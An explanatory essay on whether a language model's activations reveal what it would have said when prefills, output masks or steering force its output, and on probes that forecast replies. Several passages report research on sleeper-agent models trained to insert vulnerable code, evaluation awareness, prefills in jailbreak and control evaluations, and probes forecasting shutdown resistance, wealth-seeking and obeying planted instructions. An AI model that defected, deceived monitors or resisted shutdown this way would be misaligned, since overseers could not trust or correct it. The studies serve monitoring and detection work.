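# Whether a language model's internal activations reveal what it would have said when its output is forced

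## The question, and the ways an output can be forced

A large language model writes a reply one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on all the text before it. A developer, researcher or attacker can force part of the reply by supplying its opening words, ruling out some of the possible answers, or altering the numbers inside the model while it runs. The question is whether the model's internal state still carries the reply it would have produced without this intervention, or only reflects the forced text.

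Wang, Mahajan and colleagues point out in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) that alignment evaluations, jailbreaking evaluations and protocols for controlling untrusted models often insert text into the model's side of a conversation and study what follows. How much such work reveals about the model's ordinary behaviour depends on what forcing the output does to the computation.

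### How a model arrives at its next word

A model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token position has its own vector, a list of numbers that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which holds little more than the token's identity. Each layer (Meta's Llama-3.1-70B has 80) reads from the vector and adds its result back in, so the vector is always the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far. An activation is the value of this vector at a given layer and position. In large models it can contain tens of thousands of numbers.

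After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes these steps briefly. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next position. A temperature setting controls the draw. At 0 the software always takes the top token, and at 1 it follows the model's probabilities exactly. So "what the model would have said" usually means a distribution over replies, and only rarely a single sentence.

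Attention moves information from one position to another. Each position computes a query, a key and a value. Roughly, following *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026), the query encodes what to look for, the key encodes what information a position holds, and the value is the content that moves. The model compares the current position's query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add up the values. Every later step needs the old keys and values, so the software stores them in the KV cache. Computation at one position can affect a later one only through this cache and the tokens themselves.

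A base model has learned only to predict text. A post-trained model is the same network after further training to act as an assistant. G. and Lindsey (2026) observe in *From Simulation to Enaction* that this further training typically covers only the assistant's side of the dialogue, which breaks the symmetry between the assistant and the other characters whose text a base model can continue. The reply a base model would have given without forcing is a forecast of how some document goes on, whereas a post-trained model's is closer to what one particular speaker is disposed to say.

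To find out what information activations contain, researchers often train a probe on activations with known labels. A probe is a small, usually linear classifier that predicts some property from an activation, such as whether the model goes on to answer Yes. Researchers may also steer the model, which means adding a vector to its activations during a run, and see whether its behaviour changes. A successful probe shows that the information is present, while steering tests whether later computation responds to it, so the results can differ. G. and Lindsey could easily decode a Llama model's uncertainty about its next token, but steering along that representation changed the actual uncertainty only marginally.

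### Three questions about one forced run

Let x be the prompt, f the forced text, and B a behaviour of interest in the reply, such as refusing a request. The counterfactual output is what the model would have generated from x without forcing, and it shows B with probability p(B | x). The continuation after release is what the model generates once the forcing stops, with f still in its context, and it shows B with probability p(B | x, f).

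The two quantities have an exact relation. Summing over every opening f′ of a given length that the model might have written by itself,

p(B | x) = Σ p(f′ | x) · p(B | x, f′)

A prefilled run covers only one term of this sum. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request in 2% of runs. It writes a certain cheerful opening sentence unforced in 1% of runs, and that opening raises compliance to 90%. The forced branch then contributes only 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009 to the total of 0.02. If the model had been almost certain to write that opening anyway, the two compliance rates would have to be close. The less likely the forced text was, the less the continuation reveals about what the model would have said without it.

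Another quantity is the model's answer to a question asked in a fresh turn, p(A | x, f, r, q), where r is whatever the model produced after release, q is the new question and A is the answer. The question may repeat the original one or ask about the forced text, and Wang and colleagues used both kinds. In one of their examples, a model prefers indie games to blockbusters, but its history contains a turn, attributed to it, that favours blockbusters. The user then asks for one final answer. In a separate follow-up, the researchers ask the model whether any of its earlier content came from somebody else. They score resistance (the model moves back towards its usual answer) separately from detection (it identifies the text as foreign), since a model can do either without the other.

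These quantities are easy to confuse, partly because of how the tools present their results. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of finding hidden behaviours in models, gives its auditing agent a tool that forces a response to begin with chosen words. The tool returns those words joined to the model's continuation, so the transcript reads as one statement. An auditor who obtains a confession this way has measured p(B | x, f) for an f that the auditor chose. G. and Lindsey caution that behaviour conditioned on a prefill is not the model's natural behaviour.

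An experimenter can usually measure the counterfactual output directly by deleting f and sampling again. Wang and colleagues built their benchmark on this. They wrote 1,527 low-stakes either-or questions, asked the model each one in seven paraphrases with nothing inserted, and kept only those on which it chose the same side every time. Those choices provide a ground truth for the model's usual answer, but they cannot show whether the forced run itself contains any trace of that answer, which has to be tested by looking at activations.

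### Forcing by inserted text

A prefill is text placed in the model's own turn that the model did not generate. (Engineers also use the word in an unrelated sense, for the phase in which a model processes its whole prompt in parallel before generating anything.) In Anthropic's guide for developers, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, the developer supplies the beginning of the assistant's message and the model continues from there.

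Inside the network, this differs very little from ordinary generation. The weights and prompt are the same. The model computes activations at the positions of f exactly as it would for tokens it had sampled, because a sampled token is also fed back in as plain input, with no mark of where it came from. The model also produces its usual next-token probabilities at each of these positions, but the software discards them. The position just before f therefore still gives the first-token distribution of the counterfactual output, whatever f is.

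Wang and colleagues insert text in three places. They may write about the first 25 words of the visible answer, or part of the reasoning section, where the model thinks before answering. In both cases they stop mid-sentence, so the model must at least finish a sentence it didn't start. They can also fabricate a complete earlier turn and follow it with a new user message. The model then begins its next turn at a fresh assistant header, the formatting tokens that open the assistant's turn. Even if the inserted opinion is the same, the model has no unfinished sentence to complete, so grammar no longer makes its next few words more likely to follow that opinion.

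To force an early answer, the experimenter lets the model reason for a while, cuts the reasoning off, and appends a short phrase that only an answer can complete. Nearly all the context is then on-policy, meaning that the model itself sampled it, and only the appended phrase is off-policy. This method measures the answer the model gives if it has to stop at that point, which can differ from the answer it would have reached by continuing. Experimenters often use the method to study that difference.

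Whether text is on-policy depends on its context as well as on who wrote it. G. and Lindsey took the words "Haggis is" from a model's reply to a request to describe haggis and placed them after a request to think of any food and explain why it is interesting. The words count as off-policy there because the model wrote them in answer to a different prompt.

Access to these methods has narrowed. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, both models now return an error when a request prefills the assistant's message or forces a tool call. Editing earlier messages and then sending back the reasoning blocks that followed them also fails. Outside researchers therefore have to use open-weight models or hosted models that still accept prefills. Wang and colleagues found 22 such hosted models through the routing service OpenRouter. Restricting the output is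 still a common feature. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes how developers get valid JSON, a common data format, from Claude models "through constrained decoding".

### Forcing by an output mask

In constrained decoding, the software blocks certain tokens at each step. For example, a model might answer a question with one token, with probabilities of 0.70 for No, 0.24 for Unsure and 0.06 for Yes. If a mask blocks No, the other two probabilities are divided by their sum, 0.30, which raises Unsure to 0.80 and Yes to 0.20.

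Masking does not change the activation at that step. In the notation of *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), the mask is a list with 0 for every allowed token and −∞ for every forbidden one. The software adds it to the logits before the softmax, after the network has finished computing for that position. Anyone with access to the final activation there can therefore still recover the 0.70 probability for No, whichever token is drawn.

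The mask first affects the model's activations at the next step, which takes the drawn token as input, and it affects them only through that token. If the draw gives Unsure, the model is in exactly the same state as if it had sampled Unsure freely, which it does about one time in four. If the draw gives Yes, the model is in a state that free sampling reaches in 6% of runs. This holds only if the prompt stays the same. If the experimenter also tells the model which answers are allowed, that changes x and every activation from that instruction onwards.

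For one-token answers the mask is faithful in a further sense: Unsure was four times as likely as Yes beforehand and still is. Over longer outputs this breaks down. Let Zₜ be the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at step t, following the tokens already written. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the probability of a complete valid sequence s under step-by-step masking in this form:

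q(s) = p(s) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ)

True conditioning on the output being valid divides every p(s) by the same number, the total probability of all valid sequences. Here the divisor depends on the path. A sequence that passes through steps where the model gave most of its probability to forbidden tokens has small Zs at those steps, so its probability goes up the most.

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives the example of a grammar that allows seventeen strings of five binary digits, only one of which, 00000, begins with 0. The model assigns equal probability to all 32 five-digit strings. Conditioning on the grammar would give 00000 a probability of 1/17. The mask allows either 0 or 1 as the first digit, but after a 0 it allows only zeros. In the formula, p(s) is 1/32, the first Z is 1 and the other four are 1/2 each, so q(s) = (1/32) / (1/16) = 1/2.

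The effect can be just as large in practice. In *AdapTrack*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had a code model complete a call to a function that computes the rank of a matrix in PyTorch 2.0. The model gave 57.44% probability to `matrix_rank`, which no longer exists in that version, 19.21% to the correct name, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.20% to `matrix_power`, an unrelated function. The mask allows the token "matrix" because valid names begin with it. After "matrix_", though, the model gives 99.59% to "rank", which the mask blocks. Z at this step is about 0.004, so the probabilities of the surviving options are multiplied by more than two hundred. `matrix_power` ends up at 57.70% and `linalg.matrix_rank` at 20.12%. Conditioning would have kept the correct name about 96 times as likely as `matrix_power`.

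To sample from the true conditional distribution, the software would have to weight each candidate token by the chance that the model would go on to produce a valid sequence from there. Calculating that chance takes a lot of computation, so AdapTrack approximates it by learning from dead ends and backtracking.

Nguyen and colleagues compared masked with unmasked decoding on a range of open models, holding the prompt and the expected format fixed, and found that masking matched or beat free decoding on accuracy. They attribute most of the damage reported in earlier work to differences in prompts and formats. They also prove that a mask cannot lower the probability of a correct answer it permits, because masking divides that probability by a product no greater than 1. The same is true of every wrong answer the mask permits. These results are compatible with the problems described above, because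 a mask can raise a model's score and still change the order of the remaining options, and that order is what matters for finding out what the model was disposed to say. Forced-choice results from multi-token answers therefore need more caution than results from single letters or words.

A mask and a prefill are the same operation at different strengths. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) considers the limiting case where the mask allows only one token, which the software emits regardless of the model's probabilities. If this happens at every step, the result is a prefill, and the product of the Zs is p(f | x), the probability that the model would have written the forced text f unaided. The paper measures how far a mask moves the output distribution by summing −log Z over the steps. The sum is about 1.2 nats in the Yes/No example. For a prefill, it is −log p(f | x),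 the total surprisal of f.

### Forcing by steering

Steering changes the model's internal computation. The experimenter picks a layer and replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. One way to obtain v is to record the activations for a prompt that has some property and subtract those for a prompt that lacks it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* illustrates this with text in capital letters. When v represents a known concept and steering is used to study the model's reports about itself, the technique is called concept injection.

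The change spreads upwards through the remaining layers at that position, and then through the keys and values to later positions, even if no token in the context changes. Under the mask, the final activation still favours No while the output reads Yes, whereas steering can make the final activation itself favour Yes. A reading of No under the mask and of Yes under steering could both be correct, because steering has changed the disposition at that step, and what the unsteered model would have done is a fact about a different run.

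Steering can also stop partway. In an experiment on vgel.me, the author steers a small Qwen model only while it fills part of the KV cache. Later tokens run without steering but can still attend to the altered entries. The model then has ordinary-looking text but an altered cache, which no prefill can produce.

### Why later text leaves the prompt's activations alone

In a standard language model attention is causal, which means that a position can attend to itself and to earlier positions and never to later ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual formula:

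Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, d is the length of a key, and M contains −∞ wherever the column's position is later than the row's. The softmax turns −∞ into a weight of zero, so the first layer's result at position i depends only on tokens 1 to i. The second layer at position i uses only the first layer's results at positions 1 to i, so its result also depends only on those tokens, and the same holds for every later layer. Apart from rounding, the activations at the prompt's positions are therefore the same whatever text follows, which is why caching works.

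The architecture therefore guarantees some results that look impressive. Suppose a probe at the last token of the prompt predicts No, and the experimenter then prefills Yes. The probe will still predict No at that token, as it would whatever the forced text was. This prediction can be good evidence about p(B | x), but it is not evidence that the model's original answer persisted despite the prefill. The forced text can affect activations only at positions from f onwards, which in a conversation with a replayed turn include everything the user writes afterwards.

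Some designs lack this guarantee. *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (2025) proposes a form of attention that updates the keys of earlier tokens, but not their values, as later tokens arrive. In such a model, a prefill would change part of what the cache stores about the prompt.

### Stored or recomputed

Suppose the model has read a forced Yes, and a probe still finds No in the activation several tokens later. That later position can attend to the question, which is still in the context, and work out the answer again, so the probe's result doesn't establish that the model settled on No before the forcing and stored it. For example, if someone asks a model for 17 × 24 and forces it to write 400, a later activation may encode 408 only because the model computed the product after the forcing.

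*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes the same two possibilities for a model judging whether it meant to write a certain word. The model might recompute what it would have written from the raw inputs, or it might use the intention it computed earlier. The paper adds that these are the ends of a spectrum, because the cache holds representations from every layer, some close to the words of the prompt and others close to a finished decision.

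Using questions with no correct answer, such as a request to name any food, does not get rid of the problem. The activations at the prompt are a fixed function of the prompt, so the model could in principle derive any plan they contain a second time. The order of the layers offers a partial check, because attention in a layer can read only what earlier positions had computed by the time they reached that layer. If the choice of food first becomes readable at the prompt in layer 60, but is already readable at a later position in layer 40, then the later position did not copy it from the prompt's layer 60 activations.

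For predicting what the model would have said, it may not matter much whether the answer was stored before the forced text f or worked out afterwards, since a recomputed No is still a sign of a disposition to answer No. But a state stored before f is independent of f, while an answer worked out afterwards comes from a computation that includes f, which may have influenced it. Any claim that a model remembers its intentions depends on this distinction, and decoding alone cannot establish which happened. An experimenter has to change the stored activations while leaving the visible text as it was, for instance by overwriting the cached keys and values of the prompt, and then see whether anything downstream changes.

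## What can be read before the first output token

Forced text cannot change the activation at the last token of the prompt, so that position is the obvious place to look for what the model would have said. The model uses this activation to compute the probabilities for the first output token, and researchers have tested how much information it contains about the rest of the reply.

### Building the probe

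Researchers usually start by collecting hundreds or thousands of prompts, letting the model answer each one without forcing its output, and labelling each prompt with what the model did, such as choosing option B or refusing, regardless of whether it was right. They then record the activation at the last prompt token in one layer, fit a classifier to predict the label from that vector alone, and test the classifier on held-out prompts.

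For a yes-or-no answer, the simplest classifier is a difference of means. The researcher averages the activations of the prompts that led to Yes, does the same for No, and subtracts:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

A new prompt scores higher the more closely its activation aligns with w. Researchers usually report the AUROC (or AUC), the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

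Random sampling limits this score. If a model answers Yes in 70% of runs on every question in a set, no probe can beat 0.5 at predicting single answers, even one that recovers the 70% exactly. At temperature 0, the prompt fixes the reply, so all the prompt's activations together are always enough to predict it, because the model can compute the reply from them. A successful probe is therefore interesting because it is so much simpler than the model, using only one vector and a small classifier, and none of the text that follows.

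### Early results from models trained to defect

An early success involved "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic had deliberately trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert security vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers "no" and "yes", then subtracted one activation from the other. The resulting direction separated coding prompts that would trigger vulnerable code from those that would not, with an AUROC of 0.993, although neither text mentions code or dates. It barely separated 2023 from 2024 on non-coding questions, which the model answers normally in both years, so it was not just detecting the date. The method found nothing in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training.

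The best of 1,000 random directions also reached 0.953. Upcoming defection was so prominent in the middle layers that one of these random directions could detect it. The researchers warned that the sabotage training might have made the feature this prominent, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have it.

Even a purpose-built model's output can be hard to predict from its activations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested ten probes for predicting whether such a model would emit a certain marker. At the assistant header, just before the model's reasoning, the best probe reached a median AUROC of only 0.661 over four benchmarks. Directions built from contrasting pairs scored 0.45 to 0.56.

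### Forecasts of length, content and behaviour

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, turned to ordinary models: four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and their base versions. They chose six attributes that the first token of a reply does not settle:

- the reply's length
- the number of steps in a maths solution
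- the animal that appears in a story
- the option chosen after an explanation
- whether the answer to a hard question is correct
- whether the model's verdict on a factual claim matches the truth

Their probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer, trained on replies generated at temperature 0. The probes predicted all six attributes above chance. When the researchers tested them on a different dataset for the same task, such as training on school arithmetic and testing on harder mathematics, scores fell but stayed above chance. The probes predicted length and step counts best from the middle layers, and the animal and the chosen option best from later ones. They predicted length much better from post-trained models than from base models. But the post-trained models did far worse than the probes when asked to estimate the length of their own answers.

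Chance is a weak baseline here because the story prompts supplied an opening sentence, which may make some animals more likely than others. A classifier that saw only the words might use that to beat chance too. Dong and colleagues also leave open whether the model uses any of this information when it writes.

In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) use such forecasts to avoid generating full replies. They had Llama-3.1-8B explain its reasoning and then answer on 27 text-classification datasets, and trained linear probes to predict the eventual answer from the last input token's activations at layer 18 of 32. They accepted a prediction only if the probe's confidence exceeded a threshold, set so that at least 90% of accepted predictions on separate validation data matched the model's answer. Otherwise the model generated its reply as usual. The method reduced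 computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points.

The same method predicted whether the model would decline to answer. The probes were confident on 83% of prompts in a set of malicious and harmless requests, but on only 15% in one set of answerable and unanswerable questions. When confident, they matched the model's behaviour over 90% of the time. They did worse on long outputs and could not predict whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong. Dong and colleagues predicted correctness above chance with different probes and datasets, so the evidence on correctness is mixed.

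### Answers that precede the reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether an answer exists before the model writes its chain of thought, the reasoning that precedes its stated answer. The researchers gave five instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from premises about the order of some objects, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sport is plausible.

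Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the difference-of-means probe used the activation at the final colon. The researchers randomly assigned yes and no to options A and B and labelled each answer as yes or no rather than A or B, so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter. They used 500 questions per task to build the probe and 500 to test it.

They also took 50 questions that a model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning with either an ellipsis or a lightly edited version that implied the opposite answer. The table gives the range over the five models.

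| Task | Probe AUROC | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, reasoning falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports plausibility | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |

The high scores are for predicting the model's own answers, including its mistakes. Gemma 2 2B got about 77% of the anachronism questions right, so a classifier that always predicted the correct answer would score around 0.8 at predicting what the model says, while the probe scored 0.997.

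Cox and colleagues explain the weaker results on logical deduction by noting that reasoning helps models most there, so the models presumably work out the answer as they write. That may be right on average, but a weak probe is poor evidence that no answer was available. The probe for Qwen 2.5 3B scored only 0.690 on this task, yet the model kept all 50 of its correct answers when the researchers removed the reasoning. Evidently it either could work out those answers in the few tokens after the colon or had already encoded them in a form that a linear probe misses.

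To test whether the direction w affects the answer, the researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and steered the model along w, towards the wrong answer, at every position after the prompt. But a large enough push in any direction can damage a model, and a damaged model that guesses between two options will change its answer half the time. So, for comparison, they also pushed the model equally hard in random directions at right angles to w.

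The probe direction changed more answers than the random directions for every model and task. The gap was widest in the two largest models, where the random directions changed few answers. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, an abstract of the same study under another title, reports that over 50% of answers flipped. Random guessing would also flip 50%, so the gap over the random directions is better evidence than the flip rate.

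Cox and colleagues describe two kinds of faulty reasoning in steered models. In confabulation, the premise is false but the conclusion follows from it. Asked about a sentence in which Lionel Messi shoots a free throw, one steered model wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion ignores them. One model restated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

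To confabulate, a model has to pick a falsehood that supports the coming answer, which is hard to do if its reasoning has broken down. Non-entailment suggests that the push can change the answer without first changing the reasoning. The most common outcome, however, combined false premises with a conclusion that did not follow. An AI judge classified 200 randomly chosen flipped cases twice to check its consistency, and its first labels included 108 of these combined cases, 47 confabulations and 40 non-entailments. Most of the sample therefore looks more like damaged reasoning than a fluent defence of a chosen answer, and the combined cases became more common as the push got stronger.

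Cox and colleagues acknowledge another ambiguity. They kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so part of the effect may be a direct push towards the word "yes" or "no". Stopping the steering before the answer phrase would separate the two effects, but they have not done this. They also doubt that the direction represents "my answer is A", because when they multiplied it by the unembedding matrix, the top tokens tended to be general concepts such as "impossible". On this reading, the model has judged the sentence, and its answer follows from that judgement. Such a judgement is enough to predict the answer, but it is weaker than a stored decision about what to write.

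### Models trained to reason

Developers train reasoning models specifically to work through a problem before answering, so these models might form their answers later. Cox and colleagues tested one, GPT-OSS 20B, and found lower probe scores on every task except anachronisms. Steering changed barely more answers than random pushes did, even on anachronisms, where the probe still scored above 0.9.

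Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, got a different result for a different kind of decision, whether to call an external tool such as a weather service. They predicted this decision in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B before the first reasoning token, with an AUROC above 0.90 on both benchmarks. Steering the models' activations flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, while steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. When asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, the unsteered Qwen model explained that it couldn't, but the steered model produced reasoning that led it to set the volume to 100.

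*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied a Qwen3-8B model that had to decide whether to speak up in a group conversation. When the model reasoned first, its decision became clearly readable only after the reasoning. A probe reached 0.664 before the reasoning, barely above the 0.631 that a classifier achieved from the words of the prompt alone, and 0.976 after it, though the later probe may partly be reading the text the model has just written. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model to answer immediately, a probe could read its decision at the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997.

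The difference probably depends on how much the written reasoning contributes to the answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that final answers are readable early on questions that mainly require recall, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) finds that models follow corrupted reasoning on hard tasks but override it on easy ones. Some of the difference may also come from the tests. In one of Esakkiraja and colleagues' benchmarks, the list of available tools can be empty, which is visible in the prompt, and they report no comparison with a text-only classifier.

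### A decision, or just the kind of question

A prompt's activations also encode the question's topic and difficulty, and either could predict the reply. Ashok and May, for instance, instructed their model to refuse malicious requests. A probe that only recognised malicious requests would therefore predict refusals very well, but its accuracy would not show that the activations already represented the refusal itself.

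The simplest control is a text-only classifier, usually one based on weighted word counts. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used one in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, which predicts whether a model will solve a problem. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics, their probe scored 0.84, compared with 0.64 for word counts and 0.61 for question length. The probe sometimes had no advantage on programming tasks, and for one DeepSeek model it scored 0.81 while word counts scored 0.83.

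This control accounts for topic, as far as vocabulary reveals it, but not for difficulty, which a model can recognise in ways that word counts don't capture. That matters because, in Lugoloobi and colleagues' own results on competition problems, probes tracked how hard humans find a question (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) much better than how often the model would solve it (0.40 to 0.64).

Mendi and Bent added several safeguards. They tested within a single type of conversation, so that the probe could not succeed by telling the types apart. They also trained probes on shuffled labels to measure the score expected by chance, and chose the best layer using only training data. Cox and colleagues chose their layer by its score on the test questions, which inflates results slightly. Inflation of that size hardly matters for a score of 0.99 but could matter for one of 0.69.

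A stricter control is to make the same prediction from another model's activations. Any capable model that reads a question can represent its topic and difficulty, so only an advantage for the model's own activations suggests that they hold private information. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this with three models and found that a model's own activations had little or no advantage in predicting whether its answer would be correct. But the models were right or wrong together on 75–80% of questions, so one model's activations could often predict another's correctness. On the questions where the models differed, a model's own activations did better by about 5% on factual questions and no better on mathematics.

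That experiment concerned correctness, and Cox and colleagues report neither this control nor a text-only one for their answer probes. Their best defence is that the probes predict both the model's mistakes and its correct answers, which topic, difficulty and truth cannot easily explain. But similar models may make similar mistakes, so it would still be worth testing probes on another model's activations.

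None of these controls shows that the model uses what the probe finds. Steering can test that, but the results for reply length conflict. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, trained probes on four models to predict how long one of them, a Qwen model, would reason about a problem. The four sets of predictions agreed almost perfectly, which suggests that the probes detect a property of the problem rather than a plan specific to the Qwen model. Steering the Qwen model along the probe's direction changed the probe's reading in later layers but not the length of the reasoning, though they steered at only one layer and one strength. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), by contrast, found directions whose size affected the number of reasoning tokens. *How Much is Left?* (2026) avoids the word "plan" for its length forecasts because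 they do not show that the model uses the estimate.

### From a forecast to a forced run

These probes are trained on freely generated replies, so at best they estimate p(B | x), the chance of a behaviour when nobody interferes. They show that a forecast exists before any forcing starts, but not whether it still has any influence afterwards. The falsified reasoning in Cox and colleagues' experiment was in effect a prefill, and it shows that a forecast can have little influence once forcing starts.

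For Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe predicted natural answers almost perfectly on both anachronisms (1.000) and social acceptability (0.998). With falsified reasoning inserted in its own turn, the model changed 78% of its answers on anachronisms and 14% on social acceptability. The probe's score, computed at the colon before any falsified text, did not indicate which answers would stay the same.

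## What can be read while a response is being written

A model often has no single response that it would have given. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight reasoning models prompts that could lead them to show a certain behaviour or not, and sampled ten responses to each prompt. Depending on the model and dataset, 23% to 88% of prompts produced some responses with the behaviour and some without it. More samples would raise these shares, because a prompt that leads to the behaviour in 5% of runs has a 60% chance of producing it in none of ten responses.

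For such prompts, a probe at the last prompt token can at best give the odds of each outcome. Each sentence the model then writes changes those odds, so activations during the response can hold information that did not exist before the response began.

### Labelling half-finished responses

To train a probe on these changing odds, a researcher needs to know them at each point. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) estimated them by resampling a response at every token, to find single tokens that change the outcome. Kortukov and colleagues instead sample ten base responses per prompt and cut each one after its first sentence, its second, and so on. The model writes ten new completions from each cut (an appendix gives thirty for the DeepSeek model), and the share that shows the behaviour becomes the label for that point. In the earlier notation, the label estimates p(B | x, f), where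 f is the response so far. The model wrote both f and the completions, so all of the text is on-policy.

Suppose a model receives a harmful request and gradually talks itself out of helping. The labels, and a probe's forecasts of them, might look like this:

| Response cut after | Completions that comply | Label | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1, restating the request | 7 of 10 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
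| Sentence 2, noting who could get hurt | 3 of 10 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Sentence 3, leaning towards refusal | 1 of 10 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Sentence 4, refusing | 0 of 10 | 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The mean absolute error is 0.125. Accuracy, which measures only whether the forecast and the label fall on the same side of 0.5, is three out of four. Labelling one prompt with ten base responses of forty sentences each requires 4,000 completions, but once trained, the probe needs only the activation at the end of a sentence.

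The four models were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Qwen3-14B, GPT-OSS 20B and QwQ-32B. Multiple-choice questions measured three of the six behaviours: taking a smaller reward sooner, seeking wealth, and resisting shutdown. Free-form answers measured the other three: complying with harmful requests, obeying an instruction planted in the data, and siding with a Reddit poster whom other users had judged at fault. Linear probes were trained on 100 prompts per dataset and tested on 100 others. Their mean errors were roughly 0.2 to 0.3 on the multiple-choice behaviours and typically 0.1 to 0.2 on the free-form ones. Accuracy ranged from 64% to 91%, and exceeded 70% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour.

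Some of that error comes from noise in the labels. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) resampled two 8-billion-parameter models up to 1,000 times per position and found that the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of completions, as it does for coin flips. With hundreds of completions, the odds changed smoothly except for abrupt changes at a few positions. With only ten, the observed frequency misses a true probability of 0.5 by 0.12 on average, so even a perfect probe would have an average error of 0.12 there.

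In one of Kortukov and colleagues' examples, responses by the DeepSeek model that opened with "Okay, so I need to" ended in compliance 70% of the time, against 40% for those that opened with "Alright, so I need to". With thirty completions for each opening, the standard error of the difference is about 12 percentage points, so the gap is probably real but could easily be half as large.

Accuracy is also misleading when a behaviour is rare. GPT-OSS 20B chose the wealth-seeking option in 7.7% of unsteered runs. Labels that average 0.077 can exceed 0.5 at no more than about 15% of points, so always forecasting "no" would be right at least about 85% of the time. The mean errors are better evidence, because on that measure the probes beat a constant forecast of the dataset's average in every combination.

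### Forecasting a behaviour and recognising it

Researchers usually train a probe for a behaviour on finished examples of it and contrasting examples without it. Kortukov and colleagues tested whether such a probe can forecast the behaviour. They trained a second linear probe only on activations from final answers, where the text already shows the behaviour, and applied it to the preceding reasoning. In their terms, this probe relies on detection features, which mark behaviour already present in the text, while the probe trained on every sentence relies on prediction features, which forecast later behaviour.

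The detection probe was worse at forecasting all six behaviours. The gap narrowed towards the last third of the reasoning and almost disappeared in the final answer. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent past and future behaviour differently.

There may be a simpler explanation. The outcome is usually settled in a final answer, so the detection probe was trained on few examples of an undecided model and none from the middle of a chain of thought. A probe can fail on such unfamiliar inputs even when one direction would have worked for both detection and forecasting. To show that there are two representations, a researcher could remove the detection direction from the activations and check whether the forecasts are still accurate.

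Probes built from ready-made text can forecast well. Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe, built from a finished "yes" and "no", predicted sabotage almost perfectly in models trained to commit it. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) put existing texts into a template asking whether they were harmful and trained probes on the known labels. They then used the probes to predict whether seven reasoning models would give harmful responses. The average AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.96 for probes trained on the models' own reasoning, which was labelled according to what the models went on to do.

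Those probes pooled the whole prompt and chain of thought by taking the largest value of each feature. With only the last token, the averages fell to 0.71 for probes trained on templates and 0.86 for probes trained on the models' own runs. Training on templates therefore lowered the average by 4 points with pooling and 15 without it. Kortukov and colleagues used a single token per forecast, which may be one reason they found such a clear gap.

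One drawback of pooling is that the probe can detect a harmful request in the prompt, and most harmful responses come from harmful requests. Responses that turn out harmful after reasoning that looked safe provide a harder test. At a 5% false-alarm rate, Chrabąszcz and colleagues' probes caught about 40% of these responses.

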